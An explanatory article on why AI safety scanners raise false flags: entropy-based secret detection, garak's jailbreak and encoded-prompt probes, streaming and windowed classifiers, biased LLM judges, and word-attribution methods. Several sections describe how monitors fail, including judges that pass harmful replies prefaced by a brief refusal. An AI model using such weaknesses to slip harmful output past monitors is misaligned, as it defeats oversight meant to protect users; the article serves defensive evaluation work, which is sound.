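| One wrong flag in Codex | Use the feedback command or the thumbs-down button where available | Thumbs-down feedback doesn't immediately lift account-level checks |
| A clearly harmless request is blocked repeatedly | Contact Support | Support needs details of the request |
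| Loss of API access | Contact Support to ask for access before the seven-day period ends | OpenAI promises no particular response time |
| A warning about cyber abuse | Use the appeal link in the email | The reviewers may not reveal what caused the warning |
| Failed Daybreak verification | No appeal or second attempt, as of August 2026 | Support can't change the result |

For a repeated block, OpenAI asks for the exact message, the model and product, the time with its time zone, the request ID if available and a short description of the task that leaves out passwords and confidential data. An organisation disputing a block on approved Daybreak work should also include its organisation and project IDs and state whether it owns the systems involved or has permission to test them. Its analyst can gather most of this from the logs, but proof of permission may have to come from the team that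 arranged the test.

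## Encoded text in responses: secret scanners and vulnerability scanners

A company that runs its own scanner can usually see which text triggered a flag, while OpenAI's and Anthropic's customers often can't. But seeing the text doesn't help much if it is `b7e04c91b3f7a2eb5b0c7d4e19fb63a7c2e07b5d`, because nobody can tell by reading the string whether it is, say, the key to a payment system or the name of an old version of a file.

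Two kinds of tool run into this problem. Secret scanners look for keys and passwords in text that people send to a model or get back from it. Vulnerability scanners test a model before a company deploys it by sending it attack prompts and automatically judging whether each response is a failure.

### Why harmless responses contain encoded text

Encoding means rewriting data in a fixed set of characters. Hexadecimal uses 16 characters, the digits and the letters a to f. Base64 uses 64: capital and small letters, digits and two symbols, usually + and /. It turns every three bytes into four characters, so a 30-kilobyte image becomes 40,000 characters. People mainly use Base64 to send binary data over channels that handle only text reliably, according to *Base64 Generic high entropy secret*, a page by the secret-scanner maker GitGuardian.

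Coding assistants produce such text for many reasons. If a user asks for a web page with a logo, the answer may contain the logo in Base64. If a user asks which change broke a program, the answer may give a commit hash, the 40-character code that identifies a saved version in the version-control system Git. Other answers contain checksums for downloads, sample login tokens, record identifiers or program code compressed into one long line.

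Anyone can decode Base64 without a key because it isn't encryption. But programs often use it to write out encrypted data, which is still unreadable after decoding.

### LLM Guard and detect-secrets

LLM Guard, an open-source collection of scanners from the security company Protect AI, includes one that searches users' prompts for keys and passwords and redacts them before the model reads the prompt (Protect AI, *Secrets Scanner*). It uses detect-secrets, a library that Yelp (2018) presented as a way to keep secrets out of source code. Other products run the same library on responses. A validator from Guardrails AI, for example, checks input or output and replaces any secret it finds with asterisks, so a false flag on the logo would leave asterisks where the image should be.

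The documentation for Yelp's *detect-secrets* describes three ways of finding a secret:

- Pattern rules look for known formats, such as the access keys of Amazon's cloud service.
- A keyword rule looks for variable names that often go with secrets, such as "password", and ignores the value.
- Entropy rules look for strings that seem random, with one rule for hexadecimal and another for Base64.

An analyst can explain a flag from a pattern or keyword rule by pointing to the format or the name, but she can explain a flag from an entropy rule only by saying that the string looked random.

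### Why entropy can't identify a secret

Shannon entropy measures how evenly a string uses its characters:

H = −Σ p(c) × log₂ p(c)

The sum runs over the different characters in the string, and p(c) is the share of the string that consists of character c. A string of identical characters has an entropy of 0 bits. If a string contains n different characters equally often, its entropy is log₂ n, so hexadecimal text can't exceed 4 bits and Base64 text can't exceed about 6. By default, detect-secrets flags hexadecimal strings with an entropy above 3.0 and Base64 strings with an entropy above 4.5, but users can change both limits.

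The table compares the hash of the first commit in the Linux kernel's public Git repository with the invented key from the start of this section. For a string of 40 characters, the formula becomes log₂ 40 − (1/40) × Σ n × log₂ n, where n is the number of times each distinct character occurs.

| | Commit hash | Invented key |
|---|---|---|
| String | `1da177e4c3f41524e886b7f1b8a0c1fc7321cac2` | `b7e04c91b3f7a2eb5b0c7d4e19fb63a7c2e07b5d` |
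| Most frequent characters | 1 (six times), c (five), 7 (four) | b (six times), 7 (five), e (four) |
| Calculation | 5.32 − 1.62 | 5.32 − 1.57 |
| Entropy | 3.70 bits | 3.76 bits |

Both strings are well above 3.0. A limit of 3.73 would separate them, but only by luck. The characters in a Git hash look random, so hashes and random keys of this length both average about 3.7 bits, and the order could easily be reversed in the next pair.

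Entropy also ignores the order of the characters. Hamilton (2026), who maintains a plugin for map coordinates, complained on a mailing list that a scanner had reported two lines of his code as possible secrets. One contained the alphabet without I and O, and the other the ten digits followed by most of the alphabet. He didn't name the rule responsible, but no character repeats in either string, so the strings score 4.58 and 5.0 bits, above the default limit for Base64. The weak password "hunter2" scores only 2.81 bits, so neither entropy rule would flag it.

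*Rare Not Random*, a blog post by the maintainer of a competing scanner, tests an entropy limit of 3.5 on labelled strings from public code. The limit caught 70.4% of the real secrets, but only 21.1% of the strings it flagged were secrets. Adding a filter that ignored strings containing repeated dictionary words raised precision to 76.6% and lowered recall to 67.1%. The author thinks some of the labels are wrong. The figures also may not hold for chat responses, which contain different kinds of encoded text than source code does.

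### Settings and context

Two products that use the same library can flag different strings. LiteLLM is a gateway that passes requests to models from different providers. Its documentation page, *Secret Detection/Redaction (Enterprise-only)*, gives a default entropy limit of 3.0 for both hexadecimal and Base64 strings. A string of nine different characters exceeds that limit. The word "background" scores 3.32, so the Base64 rule would flag it if it treated it as a candidate string. LLM Guard's documentation lists both entropy rules but gives no limits, so an analyst needs to check the settings in her own installation before interpreting a flag.

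LiteLLM suggests choosing which rules to run if developers complain that redaction makes responses worse. An administrator can also exempt tool-call results, which often contain hashes and identifiers, but any real keys in those results then reach the model.

Other scanners use the surrounding text to reduce false flags. The rule in GitGuardian's *Generic high entropy secret* flags a string only if the code assigns it to a variable whose name contains a word such as "secret", "token" or "credential". It would ignore a line that stored the Linux hash under the name `commit`. But it might also miss a response in which the model writes that the key is `b7e0...`, because that sentence doesn't assign the key to a variable.

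Safety CLI's copy of the detect-secrets changelog lists two similar exceptions. The Base64 rule ignores UUIDs, a common format for identifiers, and the entropy rules ignore lines containing "id". The second exception could make the scanner miss a real key on the same line as a customer's ID.

SailPoint's *generic secret detections* lists strings that exclude a candidate from its rule for generic credentials, including "hash", "sha", "base64" and a run of the alphabet beginning "abcdefghijkl". An exact match for that run would not have excluded either of Hamilton's strings, because both leave out the letter I.

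Some scanners can check with the service that issued a key whether it still works. HashiCorp, which sells software for storing secrets, describes such checks for Google, Amazon and GitHub credentials in *False positives*. A successful check confirms that the string is a working key, which an entropy score cannot do. If the check fails, the string may still once have been a key. The scanner may also have no way to check keys to a company's own internal systems.

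Redaction also makes alerts harder to judge, because it removes the text that the analyst needs to see. LiteLLM's sample log entry gives the type of secret but not the string. LLM Guard can hide the secret completely, show part of it or replace it with a hash. The hash keeps the secret out of the log but still lets an analyst test a guess. If she suspects that the scanner redacted a known commit code, she can hash that code in the same way and compare the results.

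### What a classifier receives

A trained classifier may also flag encoded text, but its score is harder to explain than an entropy rule, which uses a simple formula. Software that divides text into tokens gives common words their own tokens and splits unfamiliar strings into short fragments. The tokenizer that *Rare Not Random* uses turns "password" into one token and a made-up 24-character key into 22.

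The classifier therefore receives a Base64 image as a long series of fragments, most of them one or two characters long. Similar fragments appear in hashes, keys and compressed code. Unless the classifier has learned to decode the text, it can infer little about the content from these fragments, and its score depends largely on where such fragments appeared in its training data. If most of the encoded examples in that data were attacks, it may treat any encoded block as suspicious, as the detectors in Li and Liu's study treated the word "ignore".

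The analyst can't look for a trigger word in the flagged block because it contains no words. A large block also uses up space in the classifier's input, so a later sentence explaining what the block is may not fit.

### Decoding can mislead

Decoding the string seems the obvious next step, but a successful decoding doesn't prove that anyone encoded anything. The word "password" consists of eight letters that all belong to the Base64 alphabet. A decoder reads each letter as six bits, joins the 48 bits and divides them into six bytes:

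A5 AB 2C C2 8A DD

These bytes are meaningless, but the decoder reports no error because it checks only that the characters and length are valid. Words such as "database" and "function" also decode without error. The Linux hash decodes to 20 bytes as hexadecimal and 30 bytes as Base64, and neither result is readable text.

A scanner that decodes every candidate will therefore produce a lot of nonsense, which its other rules may flag. The open-source secret scanner keyhog reduces this problem by keeping decoded Base64 only if it is valid UTF-8, the standard text encoding. The six bytes decoded from "password" fail this test because the first is A5, which cannot start a UTF-8 character. Images and compressed code usually fail it too, so this step won't find a secret inside them.

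Readable output is good evidence that the decoding was right. A random byte has a 95 in 256 chance of being a printable English character, so six random bytes would all be printable only about 0.26% of the time, and thirty almost never would. Unreadable output is much weaker evidence that the decoding was wrong. The string may be an image, an encrypted file, a hash or an ordinary word, or the analyst may have chosen the wrong encoding. Many file formats begin with a fixed series of bytes, so the analyst can often recognise an image from its first few bytes.

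### How garak decides that a model has failed

The open-source scanner garak sends prompts to a model to find its weaknesses. *garak* (Derczynski, Galinkin and colleagues, 2024) describes the scanner's four components: generators, which connect it to the model; probes, which send the prompts; buffs, which vary the prompts, for example by paraphrasing them; and detectors, which check the responses. One group of probes tests whether a model will follow instructions hidden in encoded text. A flag from garak describes how the model behaved in a test, so it doesn't mean that anyone has attacked the application.

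Each detector gives a response a score from 0.0 to 1.0, where 1.0 means that it detected the failure it tests for. By default, a score of 0.5 or more counts as a "hit", according to garak's *Scan evaluation*. If any response to a probe is a hit, garak marks the probe's result for that detector as FAIL. If a detector wrongly flags 1% of harmless responses, independently of each other, the chance of at least one false hit in 250 harmless responses is 92%. An analyst should therefore check the number of hits as well as the FAIL result.

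Garak has two detectors that check responses to encoded prompts, according to its reference pages. DecodeMatch looks for an exact copy of the decoded text. DecodeApprox accepts a partial match, of four characters by default, and ignores case.

Suppose the encoded text means "meeting at noon", and the model replies that the message starts with "meeting at" but that it won't decode the rest. DecodeMatch finds no exact copy and passes the response. For partial matches, garak's documentation gives a formula for a related detector, based on how many of the target's short runs of characters appear in the response. "Meeting at noon" has 12 runs of four characters, and the reply contains seven of them, from "meet" to "g at". If DecodeApprox uses the same formula, the score is 7/12, or 0.58, and the response counts as a failure. Whether that is right depends on what the company wanted to know, because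 the model decoded part of the text but declined to decode the rest.

Models often repeat a request before they answer it, which can cause a clearer mistake. If the prompt also contains the readable text, or if the encoding leaves parts of that text unchanged, the repetition can produce a match even though the model decoded nothing. The reference pages don't mention a step that discounts repeated text, so the analyst should compare the response with the prompt.

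Keyword detectors have the same weakness. Derczynski and colleagues describe detectors that search for strings such as "Developer Mode", which a model may write after a successful jailbreak. A model that refuses to enter Developer Mode may also write those words. Derczynski and colleagues acknowledge that keyword detectors have serious limitations, though they emphasise the failures these detectors miss.

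The meaning of a hit also varies between detectors. For garak's refusal detector, a hit means that the response does not contain a refusal. A response that is only a harmless Base64 string could therefore count as a failure. The detector is also meant for English and may miss refusals in other languages.

The analyst needs the response itself to check any of this. *Uncovering Competency Gaps in Large Language Models and Their Benchmarks* (2025), which compares garak with another evaluation method, notes that garak's web report doesn't let users inspect individual failures, but that garak saves the responses in a separate file. That file contains the prompt, the response and the detector's result for every attempt, and a second file contains only the hits. Some flags from these detectors may also reach an analyst through other software, since IBM's *Evaluators Reference* lists garak's encoding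 detectors among those its testing tool ARES can use.

### How often vulnerability scanners are wrong

In *Insights and Current Gaps in Open-Source LLM Vulnerability Scanners*, Brokman, Hofman and colleagues (2024) compared garak with three similar tools: Giskard, Microsoft's PyRIT and Meta's CyberSecEval. They ran each tool against four models and labelled more than a thousand responses by hand to check the tools' judgements. They express the result as a margin of error around each tool's reported attack success rate.

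| Scanner | Attack category | Prompts | Margin of error across the four models |
|---|---|---|---|
| garak | Jailbreak | 802 | 10.7–17.2% |
| garak | Gradient-based | 41 | 0.05–0.2% |
| garak | Context and continuation | 2,852 | 13.2–26.4% |
| garak | Code generation | 252 | 14.5–18.3% |
| PyRIT | Jailbreak | 310 | 0.01–15.8% |
| PyRIT | Multi-turn | 20 | 0.1–22.7% |
| Giskard | Jailbreak | 90 | 3.1–12.6% |
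| Giskard | Context and continuation | 100 | 0.2–15.6% |
| CyberSecEval | Code generation | 757 | 18.1–19.8% |
| CyberSecEval | Jailbreak | 251 | 10.7–14.3% |

Garak's largest margin, 26.4%, was for prompts that invite a model to continue biased or offensive text. This was larger than the 23% success rate Garak reported for those prompts on that model. Brokman and colleagues say the margin corresponds to a 37% error rate in detecting successful attacks, the highest in their study.

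The smallest margins in the table are doubtful. garak's gradient-based set has 41 prompts, and a single mistake in 41 responses is 2.4%, so 0.05% can't be a share of them. Some of these entries may be fractions with a percent sign added by mistake. This matters for the finding that PyRIT, which uses a language model as its judge, was the most reliable tool, because several of PyRIT's entries are also implausibly small.

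These error rates include missed attacks as well as false positives. In four of the five mistakes the paper describes, the tool missed a successful attack. In one of those four, garak searched for "ANTI-DAN:" but the model had written the name without the colon. In the fifth mistake, a false positive, the tool flagged a model that had refused to help hack into a school's computers. The language model used as the judge had checked for a way for users to report problems, a requirement that another model had made up for the test.

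The results date from the second half of 2024, and all four tools may have changed since then. The garak attacks that the paper lists don't include encoded prompts, so the rates may be weak evidence about DecodeMatch and DecodeApprox.

Garak's developers now evaluate their detectors on responses labelled by people and language models. *Detector Quality Metrics* describes how they calculate a detector's precision, recall and F1, which combines the two. The results are in a file that comes with garak, so an analyst can look up the detector that raised a flag. Some detectors have no score, and according to the page, F1 may not mean much for those that look for fixed strings.

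The precision in that file also depends on how many of the labelled responses were real failures. Suppose a detector has a precision of 80% and a recall of 90% on a test set in which half the responses are failures. Its false-positive rate is then 22.5%. If a company uses it to test a stronger model that fails in only 2% of attempts, its precision drops to about 7.5%, by the formula given earlier. As models get better at resisting attacks, a larger share of the failures the same detector reports will be false.

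Neither Brokman and colleagues nor garak's page on detector quality gives a false-positive rate for harmless responses that contain encoded text. *Rare Not Random* comes closest, but it covers strings in source code. A company could measure the rate itself by running its scanner on a few hundred harmless responses with images, hashes and identifiers. If the scanner flagged none of 500, the company could be about 95% confident that the true rate for such responses was below 0.6%.

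## Long responses: many chances to trigger and one score to explain

A scanner that rarely flags short harmless texts can still often flag long ones. If it checks a harmless response in 50 pieces, it has 50 chances to flag it wrongly. The analyst usually sees only the highest score, which may come from one sentence, an encoded image or a quotation somewhere in 10,000 words.

### Fitting a long response into a scanner

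Many classifiers accept only a limited number of tokens at a time. Suppose the limit is 512 and a model writes a response of 13,056 tokens, roughly 10,000 English words. The simplest solution is truncation, where the scanner reads only the first 512 tokens. This adds no false flags but leaves 96% of the response unchecked.

The scanner can instead divide the response into overlapping windows. If each window starts 256 tokens after the previous one, the response fills 50 windows, and any passage of up to 256 tokens appears whole in at least one of them. Without the overlap, the scanner might split a harmful passage and recognise neither half.

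A streaming scanner gives a score at every token while the model is still writing, so the application can stop a response before the user has read all of it.

Windows and streaming both produce many scores for one response, and the operator has to combine them. A common choice is the maximum, which flags the whole response if any score passes the threshold. *NExT-Guard* (2026), a study of streaming scanners, applies this rule to the existing scanners in its comparison.

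### The chance of at least one false flag

Let p be the chance that the scanner wrongly flags one harmless window. The chance that it passes the window is 1 − p. If errors in different windows are independent, the chance that it passes all n windows is (1 − p)^n, so the chance of at least one false flag is:

1 − (1 − p)^n

| Windows | p = 0.1% | p = 1% |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.1% | 1% |
| 10 | 1.0% | 9.6% |
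| 50 | 4.9% | 39.5% |
| 200 | 18.1% | 86.6% |

If each response has 50 windows and p is 0.1%, the scanner flags about 488 of every 10,000 harmless responses, compared with 10 if each response fits in one window. To get back to 10, the operator would have to raise the threshold until p fell to about 0.002%, which would lower recall.

Errors in neighbouring windows are rarely independent. Overlapping windows share half their text, and a response usually keeps to one subject. Whatever the correlation, 50 windows at 0.1% produce an average of 0.05 false flags per harmless response. What changes is how those flags are spread:

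share of responses flagged = (n × p) / (average number of flagged windows in a flagged response)

If a flagged response contains five flagged windows on average, the scanner flags 1% of harmless responses instead of 4.9%. If all 50 windows always gave the same result, it would flag only 0.1%. Correlation between windows therefore reduces the number of alerts, but it can concentrate them on a few kinds of work, such as a security team's long reports.

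False flags also accumulate when several scanners check the same text. If five scanners each wrongly flag 1% of harmless responses, independently, together they flag 4.9%. If each scanner checks 50 windows, with a 0.1% chance of a false flag in each, the share is about 22%. Scanners for different problems, such as personal data and malware, may make nearly independent errors. Two injection classifiers trained on the same public attacks probably make many of the same errors, so the second adds fewer false flags but also catches fewer new attacks.

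Long conversations also give a classifier more chances to trigger. *Investigating Affective Use and Emotional Well-being on ChatGPT* (2025) describes classifiers that flagged a whole conversation if a single message triggered them. This biased the results towards false positives in long conversations, so the study adjusted the scores for length.

### SingProbe: a score at every token

*SingProbe Technical Report* (Cui, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) describes a streaming scanner from the Chinese company Ant Group. SingProbe is a small module that reads the internal signals a language model produces as it writes, so it doesn't need a second model to reread the text. The version for Ling-3.0-flash has about 5 million parameters, compared with the language model's 124 billion. It reads signals from three of the model's layers and adds less than 0.5% to the time between tokens.

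At each token, SingProbe scores the intent of the user's query, the safety of the response so far and the risk that the response contains made-up facts. It averages the intent scores over the whole response, but for safety it takes the highest score at any token.

A rule that relies on the highest score needs a scanner that doesn't give stray high scores to harmless text. Most training data labels only whole responses, so Cui and colleagues give more weight during training to the tokens that the module scores as riskiest. In a safe response, these tokens are potential false flags, and training lowers their scores. In an unsafe response, they are likely to be the harmful part, so the harmless opening has little influence on training.

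The researchers then had models answer questions from five harmless datasets: MATH and GSM8K (mathematics), MBPP (short programming tasks), OpenBookQA (school science) and databricks-dolly-15k (general instructions). They compared SingProbe with Qwen3Guard-Stream, a streaming scanner from Alibaba's Qwen team that labels borderline text "controversial". Its strict mode treats controversial text as unsafe, and its loose mode treats it as safe.

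| Scanner | Responses flagged, average of five datasets | General instructions | School science |
|---|---|---|---|
| SingProbe, Ling-3.0-flash | 0.01% | 0.07% | 0% |
| SingProbe, Ling-3.0-tiny | 0.04% | 0.14% | 0.05% |
| Qwen3Guard-Stream-8B, loose | 0.05% | 0.23% | 0.02% |
| Qwen3Guard-Stream-8B, strict | 0.06% | 0.28% | 0.02% |
| Qwen3Guard-Stream-4B, loose | 0.06% | 0.24% | 0.05% |
| Qwen3Guard-Stream-4B, strict | 0.07% | 0.28% | 0.05% |

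These rates are very low, but the special training may not be the reason. Cui and colleagues trained three other modules on the same data and model, and all three also averaged 0.01%. One of them weighted all tokens equally, and on general instructions it flagged 0.03% of responses, slightly fewer than SingProbe did.

SingProbe had a clearer advantage on SingStreamBench, a test by the same researchers. It includes refusals of dangerous questions and harmless answers that begin like harmful ones, neither of which a scanner should flag. The measure is the chance that a random unsafe token scores higher than a random safe one. On the 210 examples that people had checked, SingProbe on Ling-3.0-flash reached 96.0%, compared with 89.0% for the best version of Qwen3Guard-Stream. Both reached 95.5% on FineHarm, another team's test, though Cui and colleagues consider its labels noisy. This measure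 doesn't depend on a threshold, so it doesn't show how many safe responses SingProbe would flag in use.

### What short tests say about long responses

The 0.01% average is little help in predicting false positives for a company whose assistant writes long reports. None of the scanners in the table flagged a single response in the three mathematics and programming datasets, which suggests that these datasets contain almost nothing that resembles harm. Yet they carry three fifths of the weight in the average. Without them, SingProbe's average false-positive rate on Ling-3.0-flash would be 0.035%.

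Response length also matters, but Cui and colleagues give no false-positive rates by length. Suppose the harmless responses averaged 500 tokens, and errors were independent from one 500-token stretch to the next. A 20,000-token response would then have 40 chances to trigger. SingProbe would flag 0.4% of these responses at its average rate and 2.8% at its rate for general instructions. The figures would be lower if errors were correlated and higher for a riskier subject.

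The choice of dataset can change a scanner's false-positive rate more than any of these adjustments. Llama Guard 3-8B wrongly flagged 0.06% of the queries in the five datasets and 1.4% of the general instructions in Min and colleagues' test. According to *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025), Anthropic's classifiers wrongly flagged 1.50% of the chemistry questions in MMLU, a broad academic test, and 26.05% of those in GPQA, a harder one.

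Cui and colleagues also had Ling models answer sensitive prompts from three safety test sets, then compared each scanner's verdict with the majority verdict of three others. SingProbe agreed with the majority on 96.4% of responses from Ling-3.0-flash but only 80.9% of those from Ling-3.0-tiny, though it had flagged only 0.04% of the smaller model's answers to harmless questions. The agreement rates don't separate false flags from misses, and the majority could be wrong.

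A company that tests the scanner on its own harmless responses should therefore include long ones and report the false-positive rate for each range of lengths.

### Why the highest score is hard to explain

The highest score points to one passage in the response, but whether that passage is harmful may depend on text elsewhere. Suppose an assistant writes a 10,000-word report on a phishing attack, and the introduction explains that every email in the report is evidence. Window 31 contains one of the emails and scores 0.83. The classifier scored that window without the introduction, so the score could not reflect that the email was a quotation.

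A streaming scanner can take the introduction into account, because each token's score reflects all the text up to that point, but it can't account for what comes later. If the report explains only at the end that the emails are evidence, the explanation can't lower the maximum score. If the application stops the response at the peak, it also cuts off the explanation.

The position of a flagged token is only a rough guide to the cause. In the *Qwen3Guard Technical Report* (2025), people marked the first unsafe or controversial sentence in each of 813 responses. The scanner's first flag fell in that sentence nearly 86% of the time. In about one response in seven, an analyst following the first flag would have read the wrong sentence or had no flag to follow. All 813 responses contained unsafe or controversial content, so the figure doesn't show where false flags fall.

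The scanner's alerts could be much easier to interpret if it logged the scores it now discards. An alert that reads "0.83 in window 31 of 50, next highest 0.12" describes an isolated peak, which suggests a quotation or a detector error. The analyst can start with window 31 and the text around it, and a method for finding the responsible words can narrow the search further. If the alert instead reads "0.83 in window 31, with 14 other windows above 0.5", that suggests the subject of the whole response caused the flag, and she would do better to start with the user's request.

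### Other ways to combine the scores

The following invented example compares four rules on responses of 50 windows. Windows not mentioned score 0.05.

| Response | Highest score above 0.5 | Average above 0.3 | Two neighbouring windows above 0.5 | Any three windows above 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Short harmful passage (0.95 and 0.90 in neighbouring windows) | Flag | Miss (average 0.085) | Flag | Miss |
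| Harmless text with one stray peak (0.80) | False flag | Pass (0.065) | Pass | Pass |
| Harmless report with a long quotation (0.80 in five neighbouring windows) | False flag | Pass (0.125) | False flag | False flag |
| Harm spread thinly (0.45 in every window) | Miss | Flag (0.45) | Miss | Miss |

Averaging avoids both false flags but misses the short harmful passage, because 48 harmless windows dilute it. It would also flag a harmless security manual that scored 0.45 throughout. *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (2026), a study of scanners for Google's Gemini models, also warns of dilution when only a small part of a long text is harmful. The researchers found that one kind of weighted average triggered too often on long texts. They tried replacing it with the maximum score, and with the highest average over any fixed-length run of tokens. The second rule smooths out a single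 odd token but can still dilute a harmful passage much shorter than the run.

Requiring two high scores in a row removes some stray peaks. Qwen3Guard-Stream uses a version of this rule and flags a response only when two consecutive tokens look unsafe or controversial. Consecutive tokens share almost all their context, so the reduction in false positives must be much smaller than it would be if errors were independent. Independent errors that affected one token in 1,000 would occur twice in a row about once in a million tokens. The rule has a similar weakness when windows overlap by half, because nearly every word appears in two windows and a detector that overreacts to "ignore" may flag both.

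None of the three rules based on high scores can pass the long quotation without also passing a harmful text of the same shape. To tell the two apart, the scanner would need to read the quotation together with the text that explains it.

### Judges that read the whole response

A language model with a large enough input limit can scan a whole response at once, so it can detect that an email is a quotation. But its verdict may then depend on wording unrelated to safety.

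Chen and Goldfarb-Tarrant (2025), in *Safer or Luckier?*, tested this with 11 models as judges. They took responses to 576 safety-related prompts and showed each judge two versions of each response, one with an apology added at the start. The judge had to choose the safer version or declare a tie, and a tie was always correct. The score is the share of wins for the version with the apology minus the share for the original, so 0 means no bias.

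| Judge | Apology added | Same content in more words |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 Turbo | +97 | −25 |
| GPT-4o | +83 | −14 |
| GPT-4o mini | +76 | −9 |
| Claude 3 Haiku | +67 | −12 |
| Llama 3 70B | +66 | +8 |
| Claude 3 Sonnet | +46 | −5 |
| Command R Plus | −2 | 0 |
| Command R | −49 | +8 |

Nine of the 11 judges preferred the response with the apology, although the responses were otherwise identical. Wordiness had a much smaller effect and more often made a response seem less safe, contrary to the common belief that such judges favour long answers. In a more realistic test, the judges compared responses from two different models. Adding apologies to one model's responses changed its share of wins by up to 15 percentage points, while adding words changed it by at most two.

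The wordiness test kept the meaning the same, so its results don't cover responses that are long because they contain more material. The judges also compared pairs, whereas a content scanner usually judges one response at a time. A judge that picks the apologetic version of a pair may still give both versions the same verdict when it evaluates them separately.

Chen and Goldfarb-Tarrant then combined judges into juries that decided by majority vote. The best jury consisted of Command R Plus, Claude 3 Sonnet and Llama 3 70B, chosen partly because some of their biases were opposite. It was much less biased than most single judges, and all the juries agreed with human reviewers about as well as the best single judge or better. But the best jury was still sensitive to apologies and to the order of the two responses. Two of its three members favoured apologies when judging alone, so they could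 outvote the third.

Juries of scanners have the same limit. When three scanners each wrongly flag 1% of harmless responses, a majority vote wrongly flags only about 0.03% if their errors are independent, but still 1% if all three make the same mistakes.

### A test of single verdicts

Zhou, Ye and colleagues (2026), in *Style Over Substance*, tested judges on one response at a time, which is closer to how a scanner works. They added fixed sentences to 300 harmful replies and 300 refusals, leaving the original text unchanged. They also measured how often each of seven judges changed its verdict when the text stayed the same, and compared the results with those of a simple keyword rule.

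Adding sentences that made refusals sound dangerous caused few false flags. No language model changed more than 2.3% of its correct verdicts on refusals, and many of these changes were within the model's ordinary inconsistency. However, adding one particular harmless sentence to the start made the keyword rule flag every refusal it had previously passed.

Missed harm was a bigger problem for some judges. When a harmful reply began with a brief refusal, GPT-4o-mini changed 19.9% of its correct "unsafe" verdicts to "safe". Llama Guard 4 changed 8.3% and Claude Haiku 4.5 changed 0.4%. OpenAI's gpt-oss-safeguard-20b never changed more than 1.2% of its verdicts, whichever sentences the researchers added. Asking GPT-4o-mini three times and taking the majority verdict lowered its rate only to 18.2%, since the same model tends to repeat its mistakes.

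Disclaimers sometimes made judges stricter. Adding a disclaimer led Claude to flag 10 harmful replies it had previously passed, and adding a moralising ending led Llama Guard 4 to flag 16 that it had passed. Those flags were correct, but a judge that treats a warning as a sign of danger might also flag a harmless answer that includes one. Zhou and colleagues did not test ordinary helpful answers, so their results do not measure how often this happens.

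GPT-4o-mini improved when the researchers told it to ignore tone, disclaimers and framing and to judge only whether the reply contained usable harmful content; the 19.9% fell to 1.7%. Getting a judge to apply a different policy may be harder. *Safety is Contextual, LLM-Judges Are Not* (2026) reports that language models used as safety judges mostly keep to the boundary they learned in training, even when their instructions set another. A company that tells its judge to allow quoted phishing emails in incident reports should therefore test it on such reports, and also on harmful emails merely labelled as quotations.

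## Finding the reason for a flag: word attribution and guard models that give reasons

When a scanner flags a harmless incident report, an analyst who asks why may want to know:

- which layer acted, the scanner or the model behind it
- which text raised the score
- which rule the text appeared to break
- what change would have avoided the flag

No single method fully explains why a text was flagged. Logs can show which layer acted. Attribution estimates how much each part of the text contributed to a classifier's score. Some guard models can also output the rule they applied and a plain-English explanation, but that explanation may not reflect what led to the verdict.

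### Which layer refused

When a request fails, the user often can't tell whether a scanner blocked it or the model declined to answer. If the model declined, adjusting the scanner won't help.

*0%, 45%, or 99%* (Zhang, Guan and colleagues, 2026) uses stored responses to separate scanner blocks from model refusals. When the scanner blocks a prompt, it returns a fixed message and the model never sees the prompt, so no prompt can count as both. The researchers find the blocks by searching for that exact message, then use a language model to identify refusals among the remaining responses. The scanner's share is its blocks divided by the total number of blocks and model refusals. In one test on 100 harmful prompts, the scanner blocked 28 and the model refused another 34, so the scanner's share was 45%.

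The total number of refusals can be high even when the scanner does nothing. With one scanner in place, 100 of 100 responses were refusals, and the scanner produced 99 of them. With another, 91 were refusals, but the scanner produced none of them because it couldn't read the format of the requests.

The same count works for harmless prompts. Suppose a company sends 1,000 of them through its application and gets 40 refusals, 10 from the scanner and 30 from the model. Replacing the scanner could prevent at most 10 refusals, and perhaps fewer, because the model never received those 10 prompts and might refuse some of them too. The company can find out by rerunning those 10 with the scanner off.

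The search has to match the scanner's whole block message, since a looser search would count the model's own apologies as scanner blocks. A company that runs its own scanner knows this message, but a customer of a hosted service may not. An empty response may also come from another filter at the provider. Zhang and colleagues count empty responses as refusals, but a company looking for causes should log them separately.

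### Deleting words to see what changes

If the scanner acted, the simplest way to find the responsible text is to remove parts of it and watch the score:

1. Score the whole text.
2. Remove one word, score what is left and record the change.
3. Put the word back and repeat with the next one.

In this invented example, a prompt-injection classifier with a threshold of 0.5 has flagged a developer's question.

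| Word removed | Text scored | Score | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | Can I ignore this warning? | 0.83 | |
| Can | I ignore this warning? | 0.80 | −0.03 |
| I | Can ignore this warning? | 0.81 | −0.02 |
| ignore | Can I this warning? | 0.12 | −0.71 |
| this | Can I ignore warning? | 0.79 | −0.04 |
| warning | Can I ignore this? | 0.90 | +0.07 |

Most of the score depends on "ignore", one of the trigger words that cause many false flags. Removing it is the only change that takes the score below the threshold. Removing "warning" raises the score, so the classifier treats that word as a sign of harmless text.

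The method takes one run on the full response and one more for each word removed, so a response of 10,000 words would take 10,001 runs. An analyst can save time by removing whole paragraphs first. If the response has 100 paragraphs of 100 words each, she needs 101 runs to find the paragraph that matters most and another 100 to test its words.

### When single deletions mislead

Deleting one word at a time is misleading when two words interact. Suppose a prompt contains both "ignore" and "instructions", and one classifier flags it only when both words are present. Deleting either word removes the flag, so each word appears fully responsible. If another classifier reacts to either word, deleting just one leaves the flag in place, so neither word appears to matter.

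| Words left in the text | Classifier that needs both | Classifier that needs either |
|---|---|---|
| Neither | 0.10 | 0.10 |
| Only "ignore" | 0.10 | 0.80 |
| Only "instructions" | 0.10 | 0.80 |
| Both | 0.80 | 0.80 |

With the classifier that needs both words, deleting either one lowers the score by 0.70. Each word appears fully responsible for the flag, so an analyst might add both to a list of trigger words although neither causes a flag alone. With the classifier that needs either word, deleting one changes nothing, so the analyst would conclude that neither word mattered. Deleting pairs would correct both mistakes, but a text of 100 words has 4,950 pairs to test.

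Shapley values, which come from game theory, divide responsibility for the score more evenly among the words. A word's Shapley value is the average change in the score when that word is added, taken over every possible order of adding the words. In the example, each word gets 0.35 with either classifier, and the two values add up to the full change of 0.70. But because the values are the same for both classifiers, they don't show whether the words work together or separately. Exact values also require a score for every combination of words, more than a million for a text of 20 words, so software estimates them from a sample. A related method, LIME, scores many randomly altered copies of the text and fits a simple formula that gives each word a weight.

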